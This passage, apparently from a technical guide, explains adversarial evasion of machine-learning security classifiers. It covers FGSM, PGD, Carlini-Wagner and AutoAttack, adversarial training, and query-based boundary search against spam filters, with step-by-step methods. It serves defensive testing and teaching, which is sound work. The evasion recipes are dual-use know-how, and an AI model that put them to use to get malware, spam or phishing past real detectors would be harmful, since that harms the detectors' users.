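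The products in these cases all exposed information. Cylance shipped its detector to customers, Proofpoint revealed its scores, and Kaspersky assumed in its test that the service would answer any number of queries. Raff and colleagues think criminals would have a clear reason to copy the Cylance and Proofpoint attacks, but know of no confirmed case. Laboratory attacks of the same type are common, and *More Is Never Less* (Herzog, McFadden and Cavallaro, 2026) lists successful ones on detectors for PDF files, Windows programs and Android apps.

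### What practitioners say

Surveys suggest that most companies pay little attention to these attacks. Kumar and colleagues surveyed 28 companies in 11 industries in 2020. According to Apruzzese and colleagues' summary of the results, most participants did not know how to respond to attacks on machine learning, and poisoning worried them most. Raff and colleagues report that only six of the companies were ready to assign staff to making models robust.

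Apruzzese and colleagues also review later studies, which had similar findings. In 2021, many developers admitted to Boenisch and colleagues that they had never thought about securing their models. Bieringer and colleagues interviewed developers in 2022 and concluded that most did not understand the subject well enough to protect a system in use, although a third felt insecure about it. When Grosse and colleagues asked a larger group of practitioners about countermeasures, the general response was "Why do so?"

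These survey answers show how practitioners think about attacks, but they are a poor guide to how often attacks happen. Someone who has never heard of evasion will probably record a missed phishing page as an ordinary error. Companies may keep quiet about attacks they do notice, and no survey can count attacks that nobody noticed. Low concern could mean that attacks are rare, that they do little harm, or that nobody is looking for them.

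Some practitioners deliberately ignore the problem. Konstantin Berlin, head of AI at the security company Sophos, asked in 2022 why the company should prioritise adversarial examples when many more common attacks already got past its detection. Berlin added that computing the change to a file costs a criminal much less than building a tool that produces many different attacks without a recognisable signature.

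Incident databases have similar gaps. In August 2022 Apruzzese and colleagues searched one with over 1,600 reports of AI failures and got two results for "evasion" and six for "adversarial machine learning". Two years earlier the consultancy Gartner had predicted that by 2022, 30% of cyberattacks would use poisoned training data, model theft or adversarial examples. The search results don't support that forecast, but the database contains only incidents that someone recognised and reported.

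### Are academic attacks realistic?

Sceptics accept that researchers can fool almost any classifier, but doubt that real attackers would, or could, do it in the same way. Apruzzese and colleagues analysed all 88 papers on attacks and defences that four leading security conferences published from 2019 to 2021. Of these, 63% included experiments on images, only 5% dealt with malware, phishing or intrusion detection, and 20% included tests on a real system.

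A classifier in use is usually one part of a larger system. Facebook's protection against spam, for example, has four layers. The first looks for automated activity, which stops an attacker from sending many queries in a short time. The second checks for fake or stolen accounts, and the third looks for unusual behaviour, such as posting too fast. Only the fourth examines the content, which is where the neural networks studied in research papers are most useful. Spammers have to get through all four, and when they fail they usually can't tell which layer stopped them.

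Academic threat models may also give attackers knowledge that they could not get. Eykholt and colleagues criticise a 2023 attack on software that flags suspicious access to hospital records. In the attack, a doctor or nurse who knows the detection model completely hides one illicit access among many innocent-looking ones. Even in the version with partial knowledge, the attacker must know roughly 30% of the week's 82,000 or so accesses, or nearly 25,000, but a physician sees only about 20 patients a day, or 140 a week. IT staff might have access to this information, but they could probably bypass the detector altogether.

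Network intrusion detectors are another disputed case. *Evasion Adversarial Attacks Remain Impractical Against ML-based Network Intrusion Detection Systems* (2023) argues that evading them is impractical, especially when they are continually retrained. *A No-Defense Defense Against Gradient-Based Adversarial Attacks on ML-NIDS* (2026) adds that outsiders have no access to the gradients and that these systems aren't designed to take queries from them. The features of network traffic also depend on each other, which limits what an attacker can change. Yet the same paper cites earlier work warning that the most practical attacks are changes to the traffic that are very easy to make and require no knowledge of the model.

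The main reply to the sceptics is that simple tricks are evasion too. If a blurred logo gets a phishing page past the detector, the victim loses a password even if the attacker never computed a gradient. Evtimov, Cui and colleagues (2020) examined machine learning systems with millions of users, to which they had full access. In *Security and Machine Learning in the Real World*, they judged unsophisticated attacks more likely than adversarial examples and just as hard to stop.

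Gradients mainly make the search more efficient. According to *Evaluating the Robustness of a Production Malware Detection System* (2025), real attackers may not use them but would probably follow much the same strategy. They would try random changes, keep the best one and repeat. This takes more attempts, so a query limit would slow them more than it would slow someone with a copy of the model.

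The system around a classifier can also create weaknesses. Evtimov and colleagues found that vulnerabilities often came from the way ordinary program code combined the outputs of several models. If one model failed to reject an invalid input, the next had to process an input it wasn't built to handle. But the researchers seldom succeeded on the first attempt, even with complete knowledge of the software, so a system that locks out users after several suspicious inputs has a real advantage.

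The lack of recorded attacks that use gradients doesn't show that attackers never use them. Apruzzese and colleagues acknowledge that examining an input rarely reveals whether its maker used a gradient or guessed well. In their summary of the study, they write that real attackers may compute gradients, but that nobody can prove it yet.

On balance, the sceptics have a strong case against paying for protection from every attack in the literature, but a much weaker one against testing, since the evidence they cite includes phishing pages that confused a commercial detector. That evidence suggests testing blurred logos and added words first, and attacks that need a copy of the model later. Raff and colleagues themselves expect that as a company closes its other security gaps, attacking the model will eventually become the easiest way in.

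### Criteria for deciding

If the law requires a classifier to be tested, the owner has no decision to make. Otherwise, the owner can start by asking who would gain from an error and whether they have an easier way to get the same thing. Raff and colleagues give the example of an attacker who wants to change a patient's diagnosis. The attacker could alter a medical scan so that a classifier misreads it, but altering the patient's record is easier. Raff and colleagues consider the danger greatest for governments, for banks, and for companies whose models become part of other companies' products.

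An attack takes human labour as well as computing. Apruzzese and colleagues describe a 2021 competition in which contestants had to get ten phishing pages past seven detectors without changing how the pages looked. Four teams succeeded completely. The winning pair used only 320 queries but took 42 days, partly because they waited to see what their rivals did. One person working alone used 608 queries and finished on day 12. An owner who estimates the danger from query count alone could badly misjudge which attack a criminal would prefer.

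Whether a classifier needs poisoning tests depends mostly on who supplies its training data and labels. Liang and colleagues thought it very difficult to poison Google's phishing classifier, because Google trained it offline on a huge collection of pages from many sources. It is far easier to poison a filter that learns from its users' reports, or a model trained on web pages that anyone can edit. Raff and colleagues suggest attaching a digital signature to each example and its label to reveal any later tampering. Signatures don't help if the example was malicious when it arrived or the labeller was dishonest.

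A classifier is easier to evade when attackers can see its outputs, and exact scores reveal more than a plain "blocked" or "delivered". Owners sometimes reveal more than they realise, as Proofpoint did by including scores in its email headers. A model on the user's own device is the most exposed, since the user can study it without anyone noticing. In 2021, Sun and colleagues found that 41% of the mobile machine-learning apps they studied did not protect their models at all.

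### What an error costs

Raff and colleagues offer a formula for deciding whether a robust model is worth having. Robust models usually make more errors on ordinary inputs, so the owner has to weigh the extra errors against the attacks the model would prevent. The formula uses the ordinary model's accuracy (A), the share of inputs that are attacks (p), and the accuracy lost by making the model robust (z). It assumes that every attack on the ordinary model succeeds, and that the robust model errs on attacks only as often as on other inputs.

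If all errors cost the same, the robust model is better when z is less than A × p. With 95% accuracy and attacks making up 1% of inputs, it can lose at most 0.95 percentage points. Usually a successful attack costs more than an ordinary error. If it costs r times as much, working through the same assumptions gives a limit of

z < r × p × A / (1 − p + r × p).

When r is 10, the acceptable loss rises to 8.7 points. That figure still doesn't account for training, which Raff and colleagues say can take 100 to over 1,000 times as much computing for a robust model.

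The formula concerns building a robust model, but it also shows why a test is useful. Without one, the owner has to guess how often attacks on the ordinary model succeed. If a test shows that only 10% do, then with equal costs the acceptable loss falls from 0.95 to 0.05 points, and the robust model is almost certainly a bad investment.

The share of attacks, p, is also hard to know. Raff and colleagues recommend carefully checking a random sample of predictions by hand. If 300 checks turn up no attack, the owner can be about 95% confident that attacks make up less than 1% of inputs. Lowering that limit to 0.01% would take about 30,000 checks. Both figures assume that the checkers recognise every attack they see.

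The harm from an error also depends on whether a second check still runs when the classifier is wrong. Proofpoint's other defences still ran, but Chrome never consulted the servers behind its classifier when the score was low. An owner can check this by tracing one missed input through the system.

The table applies these criteria to three imaginary classifiers.

| | Webmail spam filter | Malware detector on company laptops | Program that sorts a museum's photo archive |
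|---|---|---|---|
| Who gains from an error | Spammers | Malware authors | Nobody obvious |
| Who supplies data and labels | Users, including strangers | Analysts label the files, some of which come from public uploads | Museum staff |
| What outsiders can see | Whether mail reaches their own test accounts | "Clean" or "malicious", on their own copy | Nothing |
| Cost of an error | Small for each message, large in total | Possibly the whole company network | A misfiled photo |
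| What stands behind it | Checks on the sender | Other security software, if it catches the file | Staff who correct mistakes |
| Decision | Test evasion and poisoning | Test evasion first, then poisoning with correctly labelled files | An ordinary accuracy test is enough |

Many classifiers fall between the museum's program and the other two. Their owners could first spend a day or two trying simple tricks on the complete system, using only what an outsider can see. If a blurred logo or a few added words get through, the classifier needs a proper test. If nothing gets through, the owner has learned only that the easiest attacks fail, and whether to run a proper test depends on how much a more determined attacker would gain.

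## Testing evasion with full knowledge of the model

A classifier's owner has full access to it and so can test evasion with white-box attacks, which Biggio and Roli treat as the worst case. The test measures the worst case only if the owner finds the most damaging inputs. With a linear classifier, the owner can calculate those inputs exactly, but with a neural network, the owner has to search for them.

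### The smallest change that flips a linear classifier

The score of a linear classifier is f(x) = w·x + b, where w·x is the weighted sum of the features x and b is the bias. If an attacker adds δ to the features, the score changes by w·δ. An input with a positive score therefore reaches the threshold of zero when w·δ = −f(x), and the tester looks for the smallest δ that satisfies this equation.

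What counts as smallest depends on the measure of size, which mathematicians call a norm. Three norms are common in this work, and for each there is a best way to use a change of size ε:

- The L∞ norm is the largest change to any one feature. The attacker shifts every feature by ε in whichever direction lowers the score, which lowers it by ε times the sum of the absolute weights.
- The L1 norm is the sum of the changes to all features. The attacker puts the whole change into the feature with the largest weight, and the score falls by ε times that weight.
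- The L2 norm is ordinary straight-line distance. The attacker moves directly against the weights, and the score falls by ε times the length of w.

In every case the fall is ε times a norm of the weights, called the dual of the norm that limits the change. L∞ and L1 are duals of each other, and L2 is its own dual. Setting the fall equal to the score gives the distance to the threshold:

distance = |f(x)| / (dual norm of w)

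The table works this out for a classifier with two features, weights of 3 and −4, and an input that scores 2.

| Norm limiting the change | Dual norm of the weights | Distance | Change that reaches the threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| L2 | √(3² + 4²) = 5 | 2/5 = 0.4 | −0.24 and +0.32 |
| L∞ | 3 + 4 = 7 | 2/7 ≈ 0.29 | −2/7 and +2/7 |
| L1 | 4 | 2/4 = 0.5 | 0 and +0.5 |

Any slightly larger change in the same direction flips the decision. If there are several classes, the tester applies the formula to the winning class and each rival in turn, using the differences between their scores and between their weights, and takes the smallest distance.

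An attacker who changes each feature by the same small amount can move the score further when there are more features. Suppose a linear classifier has 10,000 features, each with a weight of +0.01 or −0.01, and an input scores 5. The absolute weights add up to 100, so the L∞ distance is 5/100 = 0.05. Changing each feature by 0.05 is enough to bring the score to zero, although each contributes only 0.0005 to the fall. *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* gives the general rule that, with n features and weights of average size m, a change of ε per feature can move the score by ε × m × n.

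If random noise instead moves each of the 10,000 features up or down by 0.05, the effects mostly cancel and the score typically moves by about 0.05, a hundredth of what the attacker achieves. This is why Szegedy and colleagues' digit recogniser could withstand random noise but fail on a smaller change that they had computed.

*Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* also applied the calculation to a real linear classifier, which distinguished handwritten 3s from 7s with an error rate of 1.6%. The error rate rose to 99% when every pixel could change by 0.25, on a scale where black and white differ by 1.

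### Following the gradient once

Near any given input, a neural network's output changes roughly as a linear function would. The gradient of the loss with respect to the input, written ∇ₓL, takes the place of a linear model's fixed weights. It gives how fast the loss rises as each feature increases. Training software already computes gradients with respect to the network's weights and can compute this one the same way.

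The fast gradient sign method (FGSM), which *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* introduced, applies the L∞ recipe to this approximation:

x′ = x + ε · sign(∇ₓL(x, y))

The tester takes an input x with correct label y, computes the gradient of the loss with respect to x once, and moves every feature by ε in the direction that raises the loss. For images, the tester then clips any pixel outside the valid range. In the original experiments, an ε of 0.25 made one type of neural network misread 89.4% of handwritten digits, with an average confidence of 97.6%.

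FGSM is a good first check. If its single step destroys the classifier's accuracy, the owner learns within minutes that the classifier is not robust and can postpone attacks that need more computation. Withstanding FGSM is weak evidence of robustness, because the gradient describes the loss only near x and may point in the wrong direction for larger changes.

### Projected gradient descent

The natural improvement is to take many small steps and recompute the gradient after each one. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, made this method, projected gradient descent (PGD), the usual test for a fixed budget. For an L∞ budget of ε, it works as follows:

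1. Start from a random point at which no feature differs from the original by more than ε.
2. Compute the gradient there and move every feature by a small step α in the direction that raises the loss.
3. Clip any feature that has moved further than ε from its original value. This is the projection.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 a set number of times.
5. Start again from other random points, and count the classifier as beaten on this input if any run succeeds.

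Steps 2 and 3 together are x ← Π(x + α · sign(∇ₓL(x, y))), where Π stands for the clipping.

Hummel, Skabo and Abusaqer (2026), in *Evasion Attacks*, compared the two methods on a small network that reads handwritten digits. Their results form a security evaluation curve for each attack:

| Budget per pixel | 0 | 0.02 | 0.10 | 0.15 | 0.20 | 0.30 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy under FGSM | 98.63% | 97.67% | 84.62% | 60.20% | 27.89% | 1.72% |
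| Accuracy under PGD | 98.63% | 97.58% | 75.14% | 32.47% | 6.02% | 0.41% |

The attacks give similar results at the smallest budget, where a single straight step is nearly the best attack available. At a budget of 0.15, a tester who used only FGSM would have estimated the network's accuracy under attack at almost twice its true value.

The number and size of the attack steps also matter. Hummel and colleagues used 20 steps of 0.01, which can move a pixel by at most 0.2, so at a budget of 0.3 some pixels could not reach the edge of their allowed range. This made little difference here because the network's accuracy had already collapsed, but the same settings could make a more robust model look better than it is. Mądry and colleagues used 40 steps of 0.01 for that budget, and then tried 100.

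PGD is the right choice when the threat model fixes a budget and the owner wants to know what share of inputs withstand attacks within it. Mądry and colleagues argued that it is close to the strongest attack possible using gradients alone. They started it from 100,000 random points around each of five example images and found that the final losses were tightly clustered, with no outliers. They acknowledged that an isolated input with a much higher loss could still exist, but thought other gradient methods would struggle to find it.

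### The Carlini-Wagner attack

Some tests have no natural budget. The owner may want to know how small a change defeats the classifier on each input. The attack that Carlini and Wagner described in *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* (2016) searches for that smallest change directly. In its L2 version, the attacker picks a target class t and minimises

‖δ‖² + c · g(x + δ), where g(x′) = max(largest rival score − score of t, −κ).

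The scores are the network's raw outputs for each class, before it converts them into probabilities. The first term keeps the change small. The second falls to zero once the target class has the highest score. With κ at zero the attack stops pushing there, while a larger κ demands a more confident mistake. The constant c balances the two terms. The search has five steps:

1. Replace each pixel by ½(tanh(v) + 1) and search over v. The function tanh always lies between −1 and 1, so every pixel stays in the valid range from 0 to 1 without clipping.
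2. Choose a trial value of c and minimise the formula by gradient descent.
3. If the result fools the network, lower c. If it does not, raise c. Repeat, halving the interval each time.
4. Keep the smallest change that succeeded.
5. Round the pixels to the 256 levels of a real image file and check that the result still fools the network.

Using raw scores avoids a problem with probabilities, which hardly respond to small changes in the input when a network is almost certain of the right answer. A gradient computed from probabilities is then close to zero. For one such loss, Carlini and Wagner measured an average gradient of about one millionth at the original image and one half at the nearest adversarial example. A value of c large enough to start the search was therefore far too large for the later steps. Among the seven versions of the second term they compared, the best found changes about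 a third as large as the worst did.

The attack succeeded on every image tested. Against a network trained on ImageNet, a large collection of photographs, it needed an average L2 change of 0.32 to cause any error. DeepFool, an earlier method that repeatedly uses the linear distance formula to step towards the nearest boundary, needed 0.91. On ImageNet, FGSM produced a randomly chosen target class only 2% of the time, even with no limit on step size, while a version that takes many small steps succeeded 99% of the time.

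The L2 attack typically took 10 to 100 times as long as earlier ones, though still no more than a few minutes per image. When comparing versions of the attack, Carlini and Wagner tried 20 values of c with 10,000 gradient steps each, or 200,000 steps per image. They noted that 1,000 steps instead of 10,000 usually gave nearly the same answer, so a tester can often use fewer. Because the attack finds a separate distance for each input, one run also yields a whole security evaluation curve. The accuracy at any budget is the share of all inputs that the classifier originally got right and whose distance exceeds that budget.

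### AutoAttack

All these methods leave choices to the tester, such as the step size, the loss and the number of restarts. A careless choice makes the attack weaker and the classifier look better. The designers of AutoAttack tried to remove the choices. As *Reliable evaluation of adversarial robustness with an ensemble of diverse parameter-free attacks* (2020) describes it, the battery has four parts, with the same settings for every model and dataset:

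- a version of PGD that adjusts its own step size and uses the ordinary training loss;
- the same method with a loss based on differences between raw scores, aimed in turn at nine wrong classes;
- FAB, which looks for the smallest change that reaches a wrong class, also with nine targets;
- Square Attack, which changes square patches at random for up to 5,000 queries and uses no gradients.

The classifier gets credit for an input only if all four attacks fail on it. This matters because attacks with similar success rates may succeed on different inputs. *Reducing information dependency does not cause training data privacy* (2026) reports results for each attack on a face recogniser with a defence called MID, which had 95.0% accuracy on ordinary images. At a budget of 0.031 per pixel, its accuracy was 88.8% against Square Attack, so testing with that attack alone would have made the defence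 look excellent. Accuracy fell to 16.9% against FAB, 0.9% against either version of PGD, and zero against all four attacks combined.

AutoAttack is a good choice for comparing a model with published ones, and a reasonable minimum test for any image classifier with an L∞ or L2 budget. A full run takes a lot of computation, so researchers often shorten it. *Sensitivity as a Double-Edged Sword* (2026) used a quarter of the test images and cut the attack from 100 steps to 40. *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization* (2026) reports results for its ImageNet models on 1,000 random images. With that many images, a measured accuracy of 60% has a sampling error of about ±3 points, so a one-point lead over another model is weak evidence of greater robustness.

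A standard set of attacks can also miss weaknesses because it isn't designed for a particular defence. Some defences make gradients misleading without making the model robust, and exposing them requires an adaptive attack, which is tailored to the defence.

### Why an attack gives only an upper bound

Robust accuracy at a budget ε is the share of inputs that the classifier gets right under every change within that budget. An attack tests only some of those changes and may miss one that causes an error. The accuracy measured under attack is therefore at least as high as the true robust accuracy, apart from sampling error.

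In Mądry and colleagues' own results, the bound falls as the attack improves. Their most robust digit recogniser had 95.6% accuracy under FGSM, 93.2% under PGD with 40 steps, and 89.3% under PGD with 100 steps and 20 restarts. On CIFAR-10, a standard set of small colour pictures in ten classes, another of their networks had 56.1% accuracy under FGSM and 45.8% under PGD with 20 steps. RobustBench, a public leaderboard that tests models with AutoAttack, lists a CIFAR-10 model from the same work at 44.04%. That is close to the PGD figure, which suggests their view of PGD was about right for networks trained like theirs.

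PGD and AutoAttack can give quite different accuracies for the same network. *Catastrophic Overfitting, Entropy Gap and Participation Ratio* (2025) reports a CIFAR-10 model with 51.31% accuracy under 50 steps of PGD and 42.43% under AutoAttack. Guaranteeing a minimum accuracy (a lower bound) requires a proof that covers every possible change to the input.

### Training on the worst case

The best-established way to make a classifier more robust is adversarial training, which puts the attack inside the training process. Ordinary training looks for weights θ that make the average loss small. Mądry and colleagues wrote the robust version as a problem within a problem:

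minimise over θ the average of [ the maximum of L(θ, x + δ, y) over all δ within the budget ]

The attacker solves the inner maximization, while the designer solves the outer minimization. If the designer could drive the worst-case loss close to zero, no permitted change would fool the network. In practice, the training program runs PGD on each example in a batch, adjusts the weights to reduce the loss on the altered examples, and repeats the process on the next batch with the new weights. Danskin's theorem justifies adjusting the weights using the gradient at the worst-case input, but only for smooth functions and exact maxima. Neither condition holds for neural networks, but Mądry and colleagues found that the worst-case loss still fell steadily.

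For a linear classifier, the inner problem can be solved without a search, because the worst L∞ change always reduces the margin (how far the score lies on the correct side of the threshold) by ε times the sum of the absolute weights. In the example with 10,000 features, training with ε = 0.05 would subtract 5 from every margin, so training would strongly penalize spreading small weights over many features.

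The attack used in training has to be strong. *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* trained a network on FGSM examples and reduced its error rate on such examples from 89.4% to 17.9%. But Mądry and colleagues found that, with large perturbation budgets, networks trained this way resisted only the narrow set of examples that FGSM produces and had no resistance to PGD. The network also has to be large. Small networks that could learn the ordinary task assigned every image to the same class when trained against PGD.

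Robustness tends to stop near the training budget, the largest change the model was trained to withstand. Mądry and colleagues' digit recogniser, trained for changes of up to 0.3 per pixel, held up at smaller budgets, but its accuracy dropped sharply just beyond 0.3. Testers should also measure accuracy past the training budget, because real attackers have no reason to stay within it.

Training against PGD takes a lot of computation because each PGD step needs about as much as an ordinary training step. The seven steps that Mądry and colleagues used for CIFAR-10 therefore multiply the computation by roughly eight. Larger networks and more data increase it further, which may account for much of the 100- to 1,000-fold increase that Raff and colleagues quote.

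One-step methods take much less compute, but they can suddenly fail through catastrophic overfitting, in which accuracy on unaltered images stays high while robust accuracy collapses. *Catastrophic Overfitting, Entropy Gap and Participation Ratio* reports a model that, at a budget of 12/255, had 80.23% accuracy on unaltered images and 0% under AutoAttack. *Catastrophic Overfitting is Weight Drift the Training Loss Cannot See* (2026) describes a fast method that failed this way in half its runs. With a safeguard added, it avoided this failure in all four runs on CIFAR-10 and reached 50.45% under AutoAttack. Under a second battery of attacks, it came within 0.1 points of a model trained with multi-step PGD. A designer who uses a fast method still has to check the result with a strong attack.

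### The most robust models

Mądry and colleagues' 45.8% on CIFAR-10 was a record in 2017. The table shows the most robust models on RobustBench for the two best-known L∞ tests. With a budget of 8/255, an attacker can change each colour value of each pixel by up to 8 on the usual 0 to 255 scale. The ImageNet result and the figures for ordinary models come from *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, July 2026), which compares 186 robust models with ordinary ones.

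| | CIFAR-10, budget 8/255 | ImageNet, budget 4/255 |
|---|---|---|
| Most robust model listed | WideResNet-94-16 (2024) | MeanSparse Swin-L (2024) |
| Accuracy under AutoAttack | 73.71% | 62.12% |
| The same model's clean accuracy | 93.68% | 78.80% |
| Best clean accuracy of any ordinary model | 99.50% | 91.00% |

Clean accuracy is accuracy on unaltered images. Even the best CIFAR-10 model loses 20 points of accuracy to changes that a person would barely notice, but it still does far better under attack than an undefended model, which RobustBench lists at 94.78% clean accuracy and 0.0% under attack.

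The ImageNet figure may be too high. MeanSparse adds a component to an existing robust model, and on CIFAR-10 it first scored 75.28%, which would have put it at the top. An attack designed to get around the component lowered that to 73.10%. The same kind of attack lowered its CIFAR-100 score from 44.78% to 42.25%, according to RobustBench. Bunzel's figures also omit a stronger ImageNet result. *Revisiting Adversarial Training at Scale* (2024) used a dataset of about a billion images and reported beating the previous L∞ record by 11.4 points under AutoAttack. That record was just under 60%, so the new model probably reached about 71%.

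Progress has been slow. Bunzel found no model on RobustBench newer than 2024, and a model from that year still leads the CIFAR-10 table.

The leading robust CIFAR-10 model is only 1.1 points behind the undefended network on RobustBench in clean accuracy, but 5.8 behind the best ordinary model. Neither comparison is quite fair, since the models differ in design and training data. Bunzel therefore also compared each robust model with an ordinary one of the same or a similar design. The robust models were behind by an average of 7.6 points on CIFAR-10 and 8.5 on ImageNet. On CIFAR-100, which has ten times as many classes as CIFAR-10, the average gap was 17.5 points, or 14.0 when Bunzel counted only exact matches. An owner can use such a gap as the accuracy lost, z, in Raff and colleagues' formula, though a gap measured on the owner's own data would be much better.

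The leaderboard scores measure robustness only to small changes to every pixel, and a phisher who blurs or crops a logo makes far larger changes than that. *Is RobustBench/AutoAttack a suitable Benchmark for Adversarial Robustness?* (2021) questioned whether the scores are a good guide at all.

### Why adversarial examples exist

Researchers have proposed several explanations, which lead to different expectations about whether better training can solve the problem.

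**Local linearity.** *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* argued that neural networks behave too much like linear classifiers. Designers build them from nearly linear parts because these are easier to train. As a result, many tiny changes to an input add up, as in the example with 10,000 features. The success of FGSM supports this, since the method would fail if the network were far from linear near the input. As further evidence, Carlini and Wagner found that the target class's raw score rose almost linearly, with a correlation above 0.9, along a straight line from an image to its adversarial version.

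The strict version of the theory, which assumes that the network is linear throughout the region, is wrong. The networks in question consist of many linear pieces joined together. *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) computed exactly which pieces lie on the line from an image to its FGSM version, and found many, usually more than in a random direction. A function made of many pieces can still be close to a straight line, so this result is compatible with Carlini and Wagner's. In Hummel and colleagues' table, one step does as well as twenty at a budget of 0.02 but far worse at 0.15, which suggests where the linear approximation stops being useful for their network.

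**Predictive but fragile features.** A second theory is that networks use patterns that predict the label but that an attacker can reverse with a tiny change. Tsipras and colleagues proved in 2018 that this can force a choice between accuracy and robustness. In a version of their model with numbers chosen for illustration, one strong feature is +1 or −1 and matches the label 95% of the time. Another 10,000 features are mostly noise, each with a standard deviation of 1 and a mean of +0.03 for one class and −0.03 for the other. A classifier that averages these weak features is right 99.9% of the time, but an attacker who shifts each of them by 0.06 reverses the average and makes the classifier wrong 99.9% of the time. A classifier that uses only the strong feature keeps 95% accuracy with or without the attack. The theorem covers every possible classifier. In this example, any classifier with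 at least 99% clean accuracy has at most 19% robust accuracy.

Ilyas and colleagues looked for such features in real data in 2019. They altered CIFAR-10 images slightly so that an ordinary network assigned each one to a randomly chosen wrong class, then labelled each image with that class, so the labels looked like nonsense to a person. A new network trained on this set alone classified 63.3% of unaltered test images correctly, compared with the 10% expected from guessing. The small changes must therefore have contained information useful for recognising real images. Nakkiran replied that year with adversarial examples that contain no such information, so the theory explains only some adversarial examples.

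**High dimension.** A third group of results derives adversarial examples from geometry. Suppose that inputs have 10,000 independent features, each normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1, and that a classifier errs on 1% of inputs. The Gaussian isoperimetric inequality implies that at least half of all inputs lie within an L2 distance of 2.33 of an error, wherever the errors are. A typical input has a length of about 100, so that distance is little more than 2% of its length. Gilmer and colleagues demonstrated a related effect in 2018 with a network that classified points on two concentric spheres in 500 dimensions. It made no errors on millions of random points, yet a gradient search found points that it misclassified.

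These theorems depend on how the inputs are distributed, and real photographs are not spread evenly across the space of possible images. People also recognise most of the altered images, which suggests that a classifier could in principle be both accurate and robust at budgets this small.

A classifier may be vulnerable because it had too little training data. Robust classification may be possible but require many more examples than ordinary classification. Schmidt and colleagues proved this in 2018 for a model in which each class is a cloud of points around its own centre. One training example is enough for good ordinary accuracy in this model, but for good accuracy under L∞ attack, every learning algorithm needs a number of examples that grows roughly with the square root of the number of features. With 10,000 features, that would be on the order of 100 times as many.

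Tsipras and colleagues' model implies the opposite, because no amount of data removes its conflict between accuracy and robustness. RobustBench's CIFAR-10 leaderboard allows a rough comparison between two models trained with Decoupled Kullback-Leibler Divergence Loss. The one trained without additional images has 85.31% clean and 57.09% robust accuracy. The one trained with 20 million synthetic images has 92.16% and 67.73%, although its network has fewer layers. More data improved both figures, so at least part of the usual loss in clean accuracy comes from a shortage of examples. But the leading model used 300 million synthetic images, 6,000 times the size of the original training set, and an attacker can still make it fail on more than a quarter of the test images.

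## Testing evasion by sending queries

Outsiders rarely have the weights or gradients that white-box attacks rely on, but they can often send inputs to the classifier and see what it does with them. A spammer, for example, can email test messages to their own account. This is a purely exploratory attack, because the attacker learns only from the classifier's responses. A tester imitates it to learn how many queries it takes to find a harmful input that passes, and what those queries cost the attacker.

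### Locating the boundary

Suppose a bank's fraud detector passes a transfer of $2,000 and blocks an otherwise identical one of $10,000. A fraudster looking for the limit tries $6,000. If the detector blocks it, there is a limit somewhere between $2,000 and $6,000, and if not, between $6,000 and $10,000. Each query in this binary search halves the range, so ten queries shrink it by a factor of 1,024, from $8,000 to less than $8.

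The method also works on inputs with many features. With images, the attacker blends a blocked picture with one that passes and searches for the blend at which the classifier's decision changes. Emails can't be blended this way because a word is either present or absent, but a spammer can change a legitimate email into a spam email one word at a time. At some point, a single word changes the decision. If the two emails differ by 1,000 words, a binary search finds such a word in about ten queries.

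This finds a point on the boundary, but the point may be very different from what the attacker wanted to send. Finding the part of the boundary closest to the original input is harder.

### The cheapest input that passes

Lowd and Meek gave this problem a precise form in 2005. The attacker has an ideal input xᵃ, which the classifier blocks, and knows one other input that passes. Changing the ideal input has a cost:

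a(x) = Σ aᵢ |xᵢ − xᵢᵃ|

Here aᵢ is the cost of changing feature i by one unit. Deleting the product's name from an advertisement would cost a spammer more than deleting most other words. The attacker looks for an input that the classifier lets through and that costs at most k times as much as the cheapest such input. The number of queries must grow no faster than a polynomial in the size of the problem.

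For a linear classifier with continuous features, Lowd and Meek proved that k can be as close to 1 as the attacker likes. Their method has four steps:

1. Change the blocked input's features one at a time to match the passing input, until the answer flips. The last feature changed must have a weight other than zero.
2. Find the boundary by binary search on that feature, then step back from it by one unit.
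3. From there, change each of the other features in turn until the answer flips. A feature that has to move twice as far has half the weight.
4. Return to the ideal input and change only the feature with the most weight per unit of cost, until the input passes.

Features that are only present or absent, such as words, make the problem harder. Even determining whether a given word can ever affect the decision is NP-complete, so no known method is fast in every case. But the spammer doesn't need this information. If every change counts equally, a simple procedure finds a passing message with at most twice the minimum number of changes. It starts from a legitimate email and repeatedly removes a difference between that email and the spam, or replaces two differences with one, as long as the message still passes.

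Lowd and Meek simulated this attack on their two Hotmail filters. With a dictionary of 23,000 words, the median attack took 261,000 queries and changed 23 words against naive Bayes, and took 119,000 queries and changed 10 words against the maximum entropy filter. With only the 1,000 most common words, the medians fell to 25,000 and 10,000 queries, but the attacks changed a few more words. The worst result changed 50% more words than the minimum needed. These figures exclude the runs that never found a first word that flipped the filter's answer (16.3% for naive Bayes and 27.6% for maximum entropy). Lowd and Meek had designed the method to be easy to analyse, and expected that a spammer who knew the field could use far fewer queries.

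### Evading a model without reconstructing it

*Query Strategies for Evading Convex-Inducing Classifiers* (Nelson, Rubinstein and colleagues, 2010) extended the theory to classifiers whose blocked or passing region is convex. A region is convex if the straight line between any two of its points stays inside it. Both regions of a linear classifier are convex. An anomaly detector that passes everything within a fixed distance of normal data has a convex passing region.

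If the blocked region is convex and the attacker measures cost as Lowd and Meek do, the attacker can pick a trial cost and build inputs that each reach it by raising or lowering a single feature. With D features, this gives 2D inputs to try. If the classifier blocks them all, it must also block every lower-cost input, because those all lie between the ones tried. If one passes, the minimum cost of evasion is no more than the trial cost. Either result narrows the range, and the attacker repeats the step with a new trial cost. Starting from a range of 1 to 1,000, ten rounds find the minimum cost to within 1%. With 100 features, that takes at most 2,000 queries. Nelson and colleagues also give a faster version.

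Their method needs more queries when only the passing region is convex. The number grows roughly as D⁵, which counts as efficient in theory but is ten billion when D is 100. If the blocked region is convex and the attacker measures changes by L2 distance, the number of queries needed in the worst case grows exponentially with the number of features. By their formula, finding an evasion that requires at most twice the minimum change can take at least 1.3 million queries with 100 features and over two trillion with 200.

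Reconstructing the boundary of a general convex region takes exponentially many queries, even where an attacker needs only a few thousand to find a passing input close to the one they want. The attacker can find that input without exploring most of the boundary.

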